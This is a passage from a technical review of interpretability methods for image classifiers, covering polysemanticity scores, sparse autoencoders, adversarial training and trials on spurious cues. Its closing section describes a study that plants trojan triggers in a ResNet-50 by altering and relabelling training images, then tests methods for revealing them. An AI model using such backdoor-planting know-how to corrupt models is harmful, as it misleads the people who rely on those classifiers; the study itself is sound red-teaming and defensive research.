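Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, report something different for penultimate layers. They represent each unit by about 30 of its most activating images, cropped to the relevant parts, and convert the crops into vectors with a general-purpose model such as CLIP. A unit's clarity is the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. To measure polysemanticity, they divide the vectors into two clusters, sum each cluster, and subtract the cosine similarity between the two sums from 1. In studies with more than 200 people, the measures correlated with human judgements at above 0.74.

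By these measures, a ResNet-50 with longer training and higher accuracy had clearer penultimate units than the standard version. This result comes from only one pair of networks, but it compares a single layer, whereas the 835 averages cover whole networks. Training could make the last layer clearer and others less clear. The decline in the last convolution during the 100 epochs is evidence against that explanation, although the training recipes were different.

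SemanticLens doesn't compare early and late layers in its main results, but it does provide evidence about layer width. Dreyer and colleagues compared the penultimate layers of different networks and found higher polysemanticity in ResNet-18's, which has 512 units. They suggest that such a layer has too few units for its features. Position within the network can't explain the difference, because all the layers compared are penultimate, but the networks also differ in total depth and accuracy.

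### An index of polysemanticity

The most direct claim that mixing increases with depth comes from Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. They examined one ResNet-50 and compared the channels of "layer3" and "layer4", which are stages 4 and 5 in the numbering of He and colleagues. The images came from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller collection with 200 classes. For each channel they took the 50 image patches that activated it most, converted them into vectors with CLIP, and sorted them into two to five clusters. They then computed three quantities:

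- S, the separation of the clusters, from the distances within and between them;
- Q, the agreement between the clusters and the class labels of the images;
- D, the gap between the best and second-best text description of a cluster, averaged over clusters.

They compare each of the three quantities with its values under a null model, in which any structure is due to chance, and convert the difference into a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is chance level. The Polysemanticity Index is the product of the three numbers, so a unit at chance level on all three gets 0.5³ = 0.125. The index was higher in stage 5, where the median unit scored above three quarters of the units in stage 4.

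Gupta and Kumar's null model for S rotates the vectors at random. They say that this destroys the clusters, but a rotation leaves every distance between vectors unchanged, so the clusters remain exactly as separate as before. S should then be at chance level for every unit, apart from small differences caused by the clustering algorithm's random starts. Yet they report that S alone perfectly distinguishes real units in stage 5 from the null model. Either their program uses a different null model, or S measures an accident of the clustering.

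Q doesn't require the clusters to be unrelated. A unit for dogs could get a high value if its patches split neatly into terriers and poodles, while a unit that responds to fur in many species would get a lower one. Gupta and Kumar say that the top-scoring units in stage 4 respond to textures and patterns found in many classes, while those in stage 5 respond to objects and their parts. The index could therefore rise simply because late units follow the classes more closely. D also doesn't compare the clusters with each other, so two clusters that both clearly match "dog" would each have a large gap.

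To show that the clusters are real, Gupta and Kumar also took ten high-scoring units in stage 5 and replaced the most activating patch of an image with another patch. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on a relative scale, while a patch from the unit's other cluster lowered it significantly. They take this as evidence that the unit is tuned to a particular cluster. But both patches were among the 50 that activated the unit most, and a unit that responds strongly to both cats and cars should stay active when a car replaces a cat. The result is therefore odd evidence for a unit with two meanings, although the surrounding image may have interfered.

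The ranking of units was also unstable. Rankings based on 40 patches correlated at only 0.42 with those based on 50, and D values from a different text encoder correlated at 0.21 with the originals. Averages over a whole stage could still be reliable when individual scores are not, so the difference between the two stages may be real, but it is weak evidence of more mixing.

### Which decline the scores support

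The scores seem to conflict partly because they use different images and stop at different layers:

| Source | Images behind a unit's score | Latest layer compared | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | The most active 0.5% of positions | Last convolution of AlexNet, before two more hidden layers | More detectors of objects and parts |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | The 200 most and 200 least activating photographs | Last hidden layers of most networks | A fall, a long rise, and a fall in the last tenth |
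| Gupta and Kumar | The 50 most activating patches | Stage 5 of one ResNet-50 | A higher polysemanticity index than in stage 4 |

The Machine Interpretability Score takes a unit's strong references and queries from the 200 ImageNet photographs that activate it most, out of 1.28 million, or about one in 6,400. A single class could fill all 200 places, so a late unit with mixed responses could score close to 1 because its strong references and stronger query all show that class. The top photographs for an early unit that responds to a texture would come from many classes and might look less alike. Scores can therefore rise in later layers even as the units' weaker responses become more mixed.

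Using less extreme photographs would test this. When Zimmermann and colleagues took the queries from the 2nd and 98th percentiles of activation, average scores fell. They published the results of this harder version by network, not by layer, so the results don't show whether scores fall more for late units than for early ones.

The scores also depend on what counts as one feature. Dreyer and colleagues describe a ResNet-50 that uses a mop-like concept to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a coat of white cords. This may count as one clear feature under a measure of visual similarity, but it counts as two under a measure based on class labels. The choice of measure probably affects late units most because they are closer to the classes.

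These results support the narrow claim that a unit's strongest dataset examples become easier to match over most of the network, then somewhat harder in the last few hidden layers. None of them supports a steady loss of interpretability from the first layer to the last. The late decline is an average tendency with many exceptions, and it doesn't establish that late units mix more unrelated features. It also may not hold for activation maximisation. Zimmermann and colleagues tested their score with maximising images, and the network averages had a correlation of 0.95 with human results, but their depth curve uses only photographs.

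## What changes when directions replace units or training changes

If a late unit responds to several features that its layer represents in separate directions, an image optimised for one of those directions should be clearer than one optimised for the unit. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* found this for a few units by splitting them one at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns directions for a whole layer at once.

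### Training a sparse autoencoder

The classifier's weights stay fixed. Researchers run it on many photographs, record the activations a of one layer, and train a second, much shallower network to rebuild each a from a few directions. In the general form that Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) describe in *Projecting Assumptions*, an encoder computes a strength fⱼ for each of m features, and a decoder adds up the features' directions dⱼ in proportion to those strengths:

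f = ReLU(Ea + c),  â = Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ + b.

Training adjusts E, c, b and the directions to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises using many features. The directions may not be longer than 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would lower the penalty without changing the sum.

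The invented layer in which cats give (3, 3) and cars give (3, 0) shows what the penalty does. An autoencoder could copy the two units, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and rebuild everything perfectly, but a cat would need strengths of 3 and 3, a total of 6. The directions (0.71, 0.71) and (1, 0) give an equally good reconstruction, and a cat needs only the first, at a strength of 4.24. A car needs a strength of 3 either way. The penalty therefore favours the second pair, in which each feature responds to one kind of object.

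The penalty also pulls every strength down a little. A common variant, the TopK SAE, avoids this by replacing the penalty with a fixed rule: it keeps the k largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero.

Researchers choose the number of features m, which usually exceeds the number of units. An SAE with 8,192 features on ResNet-50's penultimate layer would have about 34 million weights, more than ResNet-50 itself. If m is too small, features have to share directions. If m is too large, several directions may represent one feature, or some may never become active.

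### Maximising a feature

To visualise feature j, the ascent maximises fⱼ(x) where it would otherwise maximise a unit's activation. While the feature is active, its gradient is a weighted sum of the units' gradients,

∇fⱼ = Σᵢ Eⱼᵢ ∇aᵢ,

and the rest of the procedure stays the same. If the feature is inactive for the starting image, the program can maximise the sum that enters the ReLU, as Erhan and colleagues did for units, or start from an image that already excites the feature.

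The ascent uses the encoder rather than the direction dⱼ, and this choice can change the resulting image. In the invented layer, the car feature has the direction (1, 0), which is the axis of unit 1, and that unit responds to both cats and cars. The feature is specific to cars because its encoder computes unit 1 minus unit 2. An image that maximised activation along dⱼ could show both animals and vehicles again.

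An SAE can only help with mixing. The gradient still passes through every layer of the classifier, so gradient ascent still tends towards noise and finds only one peak per run.

### Comparisons with people

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, compared units and directions in ResNet-50 using the forced-choice task. They started from 80 units that Zimmermann and others had tested in 2023, spread over 43 layers. Their directions came from non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), an older relative of the SAE. For each unit they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and approximated the layer's activations A on them as

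A ≈ ZDᵀ,

where the ten columns of D are directions, Z holds their strengths, and neither contains negative numbers. From the ten directions they kept the one that was most often the strongest across the 300 photographs. Participants then did the task with photographs for either the unit or the direction.

The three experiments collected 15,720 responses from a pool of 560 people. Participants found the directions significantly easier than the units, and the advantage was larger in the deepest layers. A revised version appeared in a journal in 2026 as *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*.

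The gap between directions and units widens with depth, as one would expect if late units mix more features than early ones. But it could also widen because late directions are easier to interpret. Late activations follow the classes more closely, so the photographs along a late direction may all show one kind of object, which makes a matching photograph easy to spot. The selection method also favours directions, because keeping only the most common of ten themes can give a clear set of photographs even if the other nine are unreadable, whereas a unit is judged on everything that excites it.

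Colin and colleagues also measured how much the network relies on each representation by setting a unit or a direction to zero and recording the fall in the logit. The logit fell more for directions, probably in part because removing one direction changes many units at once.

The clearest comparison across layers comes from vision transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, the list of activations that each layer reads and adds to, at every layer of three models: a transformer trained on labelled photographs, CLIP and DINOv2. The researchers sampled 640 displays per layer, some for SAE features and some for single coordinates of the stream. They rated each display as interpretable (1), perhaps interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0), without knowing which kind it was. Sixteen people from outside the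 field did the same.

Both groups rated the features well above the units in every layer. Scores were generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle. The researchers found more abstract features in the middle layers, such as the gap between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene, and these took considerable effort to recognise. Many early features looked meaningless at first but made sense once the display showed the most active patch. One detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lies neatly inside a patch.

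This curve does not support a steady decline with depth. The Machine Interpretability Score, an automated version of the forced-choice task, follows a different curve, falling again in the last tenth of the network. However, the two curves come from different displays and mostly different networks, and the raters saw photographs, not maximising images.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also tested whether its features describe the computation. The researchers selected the features that contributed most to a class score, replaced the others with their typical values, and measured how much of the score survived:

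faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit of the class minus the average logit, C is the selection, G is the full model and ∅ is an empty selection. Averaged over selections of different sizes, SAE features preserved 94 per cent of the score in the supervised transformer, and units preserved 61 per cent. In CLIP the figures were 82 and 32 per cent. A small number of features therefore accounts for much more of a decision than the same number of units, which a pretty picture alone could not establish.

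### Why an automated score found no difference

Zimmermann and colleagues used the Machine Interpretability Score to compare an original layer with two types of SAE trained on it and found no systematic difference. They describe the analysis as a first exploratory one, and the result is small compared with the two human studies. It still deserves an explanation, because the same score predicts human accuracy on units well.

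One possible cause is how far down the ranking each study looked. The automated score draws its images from about the top one in 6,400 photographs. A mixed unit can look pure in that range, and if it does, an SAE that separates its features can't improve the score. Colin and colleagues drew their strongly activating references from the top 150 of 50,000, or one in 333, so a unit's second subject had more chance to appear.

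The layers also differ in whether a ReLU acts on them. In a convolutional network, the ReLU somewhat encourages features to align with units. No ReLU acts on a transformer's residual stream, so its coordinates are less likely to be meaningful and an SAE can improve on them more easily. The large gap in the transformer study may therefore overstate how much an SAE would help in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50.

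In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) show that an automated score can detect better directions. They scored each direction by how similar its top five photographs looked, and applied the score to an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on the small images of CIFAR-10. Directions from k-means clustering, which groups similar activations and uses the centre of each group, scored higher than both units and directions from an SAE. The choice of method can thus matter as much as the choice between units and directions. However, the study provides little evidence about late layers, because the score agreed with human judgements only in early ones. The advantage was also largest when similarity was judged by colour and shrank when it was judged by class.

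| Source | Directions | How the study judged them | Result against units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin and colleagues | NMF, ten per unit | Forced choice by people | Easier, most of all in the deepest layers |
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | TopK SAE | Blind ratings | Higher in every layer |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Two types of SAE | Automated forced choice | No systematic difference |
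| Klindt and colleagues | K-means | Similarity of the top five photographs | Higher in an early layer |

Hindupur and colleagues explain why different SAEs find different concepts. A ReLU encoder switches a feature on everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a blank wall gives the activations (0, 0), faint stripes give (1, 1) and bold stripes give (3, 3). The point for faint stripes lies on the line between the other two, so no flat boundary can separate it from both, and no single feature of this kind can represent faint stripes alone. A TopK encoder separates concepts by angle instead, but it allows the same number of active features for a blank wall as for a crowded street. In experiments on data from toy examples to real activations, SAEs missed the concepts that did not fit their assumptions.

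The measures may also disagree. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted a test from language models to SAEs trained on DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer. A captioning model describes each patch of an image. A language model reads the captions alongside a feature's activations on five images and guesses what the feature represents. A language model then uses the guess to predict the activations on ten other images, five that excite the feature strongly and five chosen at random. The feature's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. The researchers checked this score in a survey of people. Standard measures such as reconstruction error, sparsity and the visual similarity of a feature's top images correlated neither with one another nor with the new score.

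If that holds generally, two groups could study the same SAE, each use a reasonable measure, and reach opposite conclusions. The new score is also biased, because it depends on captions and so will undervalue features that people can see but captions rarely mention.

### Raw channels and SAE features in a diffusion model

The comparisons so far showed photographs to people or programs. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) compared maximising images directly, but they used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model that generates images, rather than a classifier. They maximised either a raw channel in one layer or a feature from an SAE trained on that layer.

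A diffusion model behaves differently at each stage of removing noise, so they found up to three stages at which a channel or feature was most often active and made separate images for each stage. They ran 100 steps of ascent on the compressed code from which the model decodes a picture. Channels and features both gave only noise without a suitable starting image, so they generated starting images with the diffusion model while adding the channel or feature to its activations.

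Raw channel 25 gave a mixture of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur. Channel 1214 gave butterfly shapes at one stage and noise at the others. SAE feature 10331 gave a human figure at two of its three stages, and feature 9984 gave coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right. The dataset examples for feature 9984 shared a composition along the same diagonal, but no object or texture. For this feature, the maximising image made an interpretation much easier to see than the dataset examples did.

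The evidence for a contrast between channels and features is weaker. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the images by eye, adjusted the regularisation separately for each kind of target, and presented only a handful of examples. Channel 25's dataset examples were all animals, so it could count as one broad feature with many appearances. They attribute the poor channel images to unnatural maxima, since channel 25 reached an activation of 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in normal use. But feature 9984 had a similar excess, reaching 10.6 compared with 3 to 4, so high activation alone can't explain why its image was readable and channel 25's was not.

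### Describing a feature without any photographs

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, reverse the usual procedure. Activation maximisation changes the image until the feature responds. They leave the image blank and switch on the feature:

1. Feed a plain white image to the vision encoder of a model that can describe pictures.
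2. At one layer, add the feature's direction dⱼ, multiplied by a constant, to the activations at every position.
3. Let the rest of the model run, and ask its language model what it sees.

They tried this on the encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B with SAEs of 8,192 features. To check a description, they had an image generator draw pictures from it and calculated how often the feature responded more to a generated picture than to a random photograph. For Gemma 3, descriptions from the blank image scored 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. Descriptions based on the top five photographs, with heatmaps of the feature's response, scored 0.79. Combining the photographs with the added feature raised the score to 0.84. The three methods ranked in the same order for InternVL3.

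On its own, the method is worse than looking at photographs. It seems most useful for correcting descriptions that mistake a background feature for an animal. Among the 300 features on which the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions outlined the active region, descriptions from photographs with heatmaps made this mistake 125 times, while those from the blank image never did. For one feature, the photographs suggested a bird on a branch, but the blank image suggested only dense branches with berries. Maximising images have a similar advantage in principle.

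The blank image shows a feature's effect on later layers, which need not match what activates the feature. In the invented layer, adding the car feature's direction raises unit 1, so a later layer that takes input only from unit 1 could respond as it would to a cat. Ferrando and colleagues found that random directions gave much worse descriptions, so the language model was not simply inventing plausible objects. They did not compare SAE features with units.

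### When learned features mix or repeat

SAE features are candidates for single features, and some fail. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that average scores can hide the failures, because a few features do much of the work. They define the dominance of feature j on an input as its share of the total activation,

fⱼ / Σᵢ fᵢ.

In SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features typically supplied 7.8 per cent of the activation. The most dominant features were consistently harder to interpret and more redundant, with directions that nearly matched those of other features. An SAE could therefore get a good average interpretability score even if its most influential features still mixed several meanings.

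In sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the language model GPT-2 Small, 17 of 18 combinations of size and type showed more dominance as sparsity increased, meaning that fewer features were active. Forcing an SAE to use fewer features may partly suppress the weak ones without splitting the strong ones.

The problem may be milder in image classifiers, because all of these SAEs came from language models, and a word can have many more unrelated roles than a patch of an image. It still affects how to read the comparisons above, because researchers who sample features at random, as the transformer study did, will mostly draw from the many that contribute little. An image for one of the few dominant features could be as hard to interpret as an image for a mixed unit.

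### Training against small changes

Another approach leaves the units in place and changes how the network learns. Ordinary training minimises the loss on each photograph. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst nearby version of it:

minimise E[max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} loss(x + δ, y)],

where x is a photograph, y is its label and δ is any change of length at most ε. At every training step, the program first runs a short gradient ascent to find a harmful δ, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies x + δ correctly.

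Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, maximised the activations of penultimate-layer units in adversarially trained ResNet-50s. They used plain gradient ascent on the pixels, starting from noise or a photograph, without the smoothness penalties, random movements or Fourier coordinates that ordinary networks need. The images contained recognisable textures and parts of objects. The same procedure on an ordinary ResNet-50 produced patterns that people could not interpret.

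A simple model explains both the clearer images and the loss of accuracy that comes with them. Suppose two equally common classes differ in two ways. A faint pattern shifts each of a photograph's 150,528 values by 0.01, up or down according to the class, among random variation with a standard deviation of 1. A visible object shifts 300 values by 1, but is hidden in a fifth of the photographs. The faint pattern is invisible, but adding up its effect over all the values identifies the class more than 99.99 per cent of the time. To reverse the pattern, an attacker has to move every value by 0.02, a change of length 0.02 × √150,528 ≈ 7.8. Reversing the object's effect takes a change of length 2 × √300 ≈ 35.

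With ε = 8, the attacker can always make the faint pattern point to the wrong class, so using the pattern is worse than ignoring it. The network has to rely on the object and guess when it can't detect one, which lowers its accuracy on unaltered photographs from nearly 100 to about 90 per cent. Only a large change to the object's pixels can now raise the class's logit, so gradient ascent has to produce something a person can see.

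Adversarial training substantially lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *robustness*, a software library that Engstrom, Ilyas and others released in 2019, lists an ordinary ResNet-50 at 76.1 per cent accuracy on ImageNet and one trained adversarially with ε = 3 at 57.9 per cent. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 3 spread evenly over the image moves each value by less than 0.01. Attacks of this size reduce the ordinary network's accuracy to about 0.1 per cent and the adversarially trained network's to about 35 per cent. Searching for such attacks during training also makes training several times slower.

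The training objective protects the class scores directly and the hidden units only indirectly. Two penultimate units could both change sharply in response to a tiny change in the input, as long as their effects on the logits cancelled. The images suggest that this does not usually happen, but the training does not rule it out.

The training objective also doesn't require each unit to represent a single feature. If the penultimate units are rotated and the final weights undo the rotation, the logits stay the same, even for altered photographs, and so does the worst-case loss. A unit that responds to both cats and cars can be robust if both are large and visible, and its maximising image could then be a very clear cat. Such an image is more misleading than a collage, which at least looks like a mixture.

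The forced-choice experiments from 2023 also suggest that robust training mainly improved the images, with little sign that the units became easier to understand. Robust training made ResNet-50's maximised images more useful to people, but with photographs, people were about as accurate for this network as for the others.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial changes when superposition formed, because an attacker can exploit many slightly overlapping directions at once. Training against such changes might therefore discourage overlap, which is a reason to expect some effect on the units. Part of the lost accuracy could come from representing fewer features. However, even without overlapping directions, a layer's units can mix features if the directions do not line up with the units' axes.

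## Trials on spurious cues and planted faults

Some researchers test visualisations by giving people tasks with checkable answers, such as predicting a classifier's output, finding a background cue it relies on, or recognising a planted fault. Most of these trials use the penultimate layer, for a reason unrelated to how readable its units are.

### Reading a unit's contribution

Each logit is a weighted sum of the penultimate-layer activations plus a constant, so unit i adds its weight times its activation, Wₖᵢaᵢ, to the logit of class k. If unit 300 has an activation of 2 on a photograph and a weight of 0.8 to "ostrich", it adds 1.6 to the ostrich logit, whatever it responds to. The effect of a unit in an earlier layer has no such simple formula, because it passes through further ReLUs and depends on other units' activations.

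A classifier's choice between two classes depends on the difference between their logits. To find the units behind a mistake, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, rank them by

γᵢ = Wₚᵢaᵢ − Wₗᵢaᵢ,

where p is the predicted class and l the correct one. The difference is also more meaningful than either contribution alone. Suppose unit 300 has a weight of 0.3 to "crane", so that it favours ostrich over crane by 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. Adding 5 to its weights for all 1,000 classes would change every contribution, but it would raise all the logits equally. The probabilities would stay the same, and so would the 1.0.

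In an ordinary ResNet-50, however, each logit adds up 2,048 such contributions, too many for a person to inspect. A person also cannot tell from the number 1.0 whether unit 300 responded to a beak or to dry grass. Wong and colleagues refitted the final layer to reduce the number of contributions, and used visualisations to help identify what the units responded to.

### A final layer with few units per class

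Wong and colleagues kept the rest of the network fixed. They recorded the penultimate activations for the training images, rescaled each unit to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and fitted new final weights β with a method called the elastic net. For a single numerical output y and N images, it minimises

(1/2N) Σₙ (β · aₙ + β₀ − yₙ)² + λ[½(1 − α) Σᵢ βᵢ² + α Σᵢ |βᵢ|].

For a classifier, a classification loss replaces the squared error. Penalising the sum of absolute values makes the layer sparse, because this penalty pushes small weights towards zero as strongly as large ones, and many end at exactly zero. A squared penalty hardly pushes on weights that are already small. Wong and colleagues fitted the layer at 100 values of λ and kept the sparsest version whose accuracy on held-out images was within 5 per cent of the best.

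The resulting ImageNet classifiers lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The researchers then kept only the ten largest weights for each class, or removed those ten and kept the rest:

| ResNet-50 | Final layer | All weights | Ten largest only | All except those ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Ordinary | Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Adversarially trained | Dense | 61.2% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
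| Adversarially trained | Sparse | 60.0% | 45.8% | 19.8% |

The ordinary network with a dense layer still reaches 55 per cent without its ten most heavily weighted units per class, so a gallery of those ten would leave out much of what the classifier uses. With a sparse layer, ten units per class account for nearly all of what the classifier uses. But the sparse layer makes a slightly different classifier, so findings from it have to be checked on the original.

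For the class "quill", Wong and colleagues displayed maximising images for five units from each kind of layer. They used the adversarially trained network because images for ordinary networks are often hard to read. The sparse layer's units seemed to respond to a feather-like texture and to a glass bottle in the background. The bottle could be a spurious cue, something that tends to accompany an object without being part of it, since photographs of quills may well include ink bottles. The researchers chose the five units at random from the most heavily weighted ones, which makes the display more trustworthy than a hand-picked one, but their reading of the images is still only an impression.

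### Predicting the classifier

To test such impressions, Wong and colleagues picked 100 ImageNet classes at random and made ten tasks for each class and each kind of layer. Each task showed maximising images for five units, with their weights but not the class name. Below them were three photographs. The classifier gave one a higher probability for the class than it gave 99.99 per cent of test images, and the other two ranked lower. People chose the photograph that best matched the five images.

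People picked the image the classifier scored highest 63.0 per cent of the time (± 3.0 points) with the sparse layer and 35.6 per cent with the dense layer; guessing would give 33.3 per cent. Some of the highest-scoring images were photographs of other classes. People still picked these 57.3 per cent of the time with the sparse layer, so they were doing more than recognising the intended object.

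Participants saw only maximised images and weights, not photographs that excited the units. Maximised images of late units can therefore carry enough information for people to predict a classifier's output, at least if it was adversarially trained. Better images can't explain the 27-point gap between the layers, because both layers take the same units as input. People saw different units for each layer, and those units made up different shares of the decision. The sparse layer used about 39 units per class, so five were a reasonable sample. For the dense layer, the researchers drew five at random from all units with at least 5 per cent of the largest weight, probably a much larger pool. Choosing the five with the largest weights might have narrowed the gap, though the table suggests it would not have closed it. The study also did not test photographs in place of maximised images, and photographs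 had worked better in the forced-choice experiments.

A second study used maximised images to explain mistakes. In the adversarially trained network with a sparse layer, 26 per cent of all errors, or 5,673 photographs, could each be corrected by setting a single unit to zero. The researchers showed people 1,330 of these photographs, each with maximising images for two units. One unit favoured the correct class, and the other was either the unit responsible for the error or a random unit. People said that the responsible unit's image matched the photograph 71 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for the random unit. The researchers had already identified the responsible unit from the final weights, but the image let them say what in the photograph had activated it, such as the red tips that led to one of the errors.

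Wong and colleagues looked for spurious cues in an ordinary ResNet-50 using only photographs, with no maximised images. They chose pairs of classes that shared a unit, showed people the three photographs from each class that activated it most, and asked whether the common pattern belonged to the object or to its surroundings. People found a common pattern in 20 per cent more cases with the sparse layer than with the dense one. The researchers then edited some of the cues into other photographs. Adding a chain-link fence produced the answer "ballplayer", and adding water produced "snorkel". Such edits changed the sparse classifier's answer consistently and the original classifier's in some cases. This is the strongest kind of evidence in the paper because it tests a named cue by intervention.

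### Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, searched for spurious cues on a larger scale, again with the penultimate units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They define the importance of unit i for class k as

Wₖᵢ × (mean of aᵢ over the training images that the network assigns to k),

which is the unit's average contribution to the logit. For each of 232 classes they took the five most important units, giving 1,160 pairs of class and unit. Workers on a crowdsourcing site saw three displays for each pair:

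- the five photographs that activated the unit most, among those the network assigned to the class;
- the same photographs with heatmaps of where the unit responded;
- the same photographs after 25 steps of gradient ascent on the unit.

Five workers decided whether the unit focused on the main object, on a separate object or on the background. The unit was labelled spurious if a majority chose either of the last two. Of the 1,160 class-unit pairs, 160 were spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one spurious unit. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units were spurious. The researchers had picked classes on which their networks were unusually accurate or inaccurate, so the shares may differ for ImageNet as a whole.

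The maximised images contributed little to these labels. The instructions allowed workers to ignore them unless a heatmap covered several objects. In their written reasons, workers used the word "highlighted", which referred to the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times and "amplified", which referred to the maximised images, only 29 times. Workers may have looked at the maximised images without mentioning them, but they evidently relied mostly on the photographs and heatmaps. In one exception, the heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, and the ascent strengthened the wires. A heatmap can't separate things that overlap, so maximisation added information here that the photographs lacked.

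To check that the labels applied beyond five photographs, Singla and Feizi collected the 65 training images in each class that most activated the unit. A second group of workers compared the top five with the bottom five, using only heatmaps. For 152 of the 160 spurious units, most workers judged that both sets showed the same thing.

The researchers then tested whether classifiers depend on the cues. They added noise to each image x in proportion to the unit's heatmap m,

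x + σ(z ⊙ m),

where z is random noise from a bell curve and σ = 0.25, which leaves the picture easy to recognise. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 95.4 per cent of photographs of "drake", a male duck, correctly. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, or 27 of the 65 images. Noise on parts of the bird, such as its head, cost at most 4.6 points, or three images. Because larger regions receive more noise, Singla and Feizi repeated the comparison with similar amounts of noise and found similar trends.

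A classifier may not rely on a cue even if it is labelled spurious. Adding noise to the regions found by one spurious unit for "bullet train" lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. Unit 925 was spurious for both black swans and hippopotamuses, but corrupting its regions lowered accuracy by 4.6 points for the swans and 27.7 for the hippopotamuses. In 34 classes, corrupting some spurious region caused a drop at least 20 per cent higher than corrupting some part of the object did. This comparison is lenient because it can set the most damaging cue against the least important part.

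The units and their heatmaps also come from an adversarially trained network, whereas the accuracy drops were measured on an ordinary one. The experiment shows that an ordinary classifier depends on water when it recognises drakes, but it does not show that the classifier has a unit for water, let alone one with a readable maximising image.

### Planted triggers

Nobody has a complete list of the spurious cues in an ordinary classifier, so it is impossible to count the ones that a method misses. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, avoided this problem by planting the faults. They trained a ResNet-50 for two further passes through ImageNet, with a small share of images altered or relabelled, so that it learned to give a wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appeared. Such a fault is called a trojan. There were 12, four of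 each kind:

| Trigger | Example | Share of images on which the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| A patch pasted into the image | A smiley emoji makes the answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| A style applied to the whole image | The look of elephant skin makes the answer "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| An object that appears naturally | A fork makes the answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

Nine methods then tried to reveal the triggers without access to images that contained them:

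- Four were versions of activation maximisation. They targeted either the logit of the wrong class or ten penultimate units, and adjusted either Fourier coefficients or the weights of a small network that draws the picture (a CPPN).
- TABOR, a method from security research, tried to reconstruct the trigger directly.
- Three methods made adversarial patches, which cause the wrong answer when pasted into many different photographs. One adjusted pixels, and the other two used an image generator.
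- SNAFUE searched about 265,000 natural image patches for those whose penultimate activations most resembled the activations for generated patches.

For each method, 100 people saw ten images per trojan and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be correct 12.5 per cent of the time. No method averaged more than 50 per cent correct. The two generator-based methods and SNAFUE did best, followed closely by maximising the logit with a CPPN. The Fourier versions and TABOR did not convincingly succeed. A tenth group, who saw the images from all nine methods together, scored highest, but not by a significant margin. No method reliably revealed the style triggers.

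Maximising penultimate units worked less well than maximising the logit. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually acts through a pattern over many units, and that images for ten separate units contain too many distractions. Another possible explanation is how they chose the units. They doubled each unit's activation on ordinary validation images and kept the ten units that raised the target logit most. Doubling aᵢ adds exactly Wₖᵢaᵢ to the logit, so this ranks the units by average contribution, much as Singla and Feizi did. Suppose one unit has an activation of 10 for forks and 0 otherwise, and forks appear in one photograph in 1,000, so its average activation is 0.01. A unit with the same weight and a constant activation of 0.5 would have an average contribution 50 times larger. The method can therefore miss the unit that carries the fault. Some of the ascents also failed and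 produced plain grey images, so the poor result is weak evidence that the late units were unreadable.

Like activation maximisation, the successful methods raise the score of a class. But they also require the pattern to work inside photographs of other things, which favours a fork over a picture of a cicada. SNAFUE's final images are natural, and it uses the penultimate layer as a whole vector, not unit by unit. Its results depend on the collection it searches. When the researchers added the four real patch triggers to the candidates, only two appeared in its top ten.

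Casper and colleagues also tested 16 methods that produce heatmaps for a classifier's decisions. They gave these methods images that contained the patch triggers and compared the heatmaps with the triggers' true positions. Only one method, which covers parts of the image and measures the effect, consistently beat a simple edge detector. Heatmap methods also need an image that contains the trigger, so synthesised images have an advantage when nobody has a photograph of the fault.

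### Later trials

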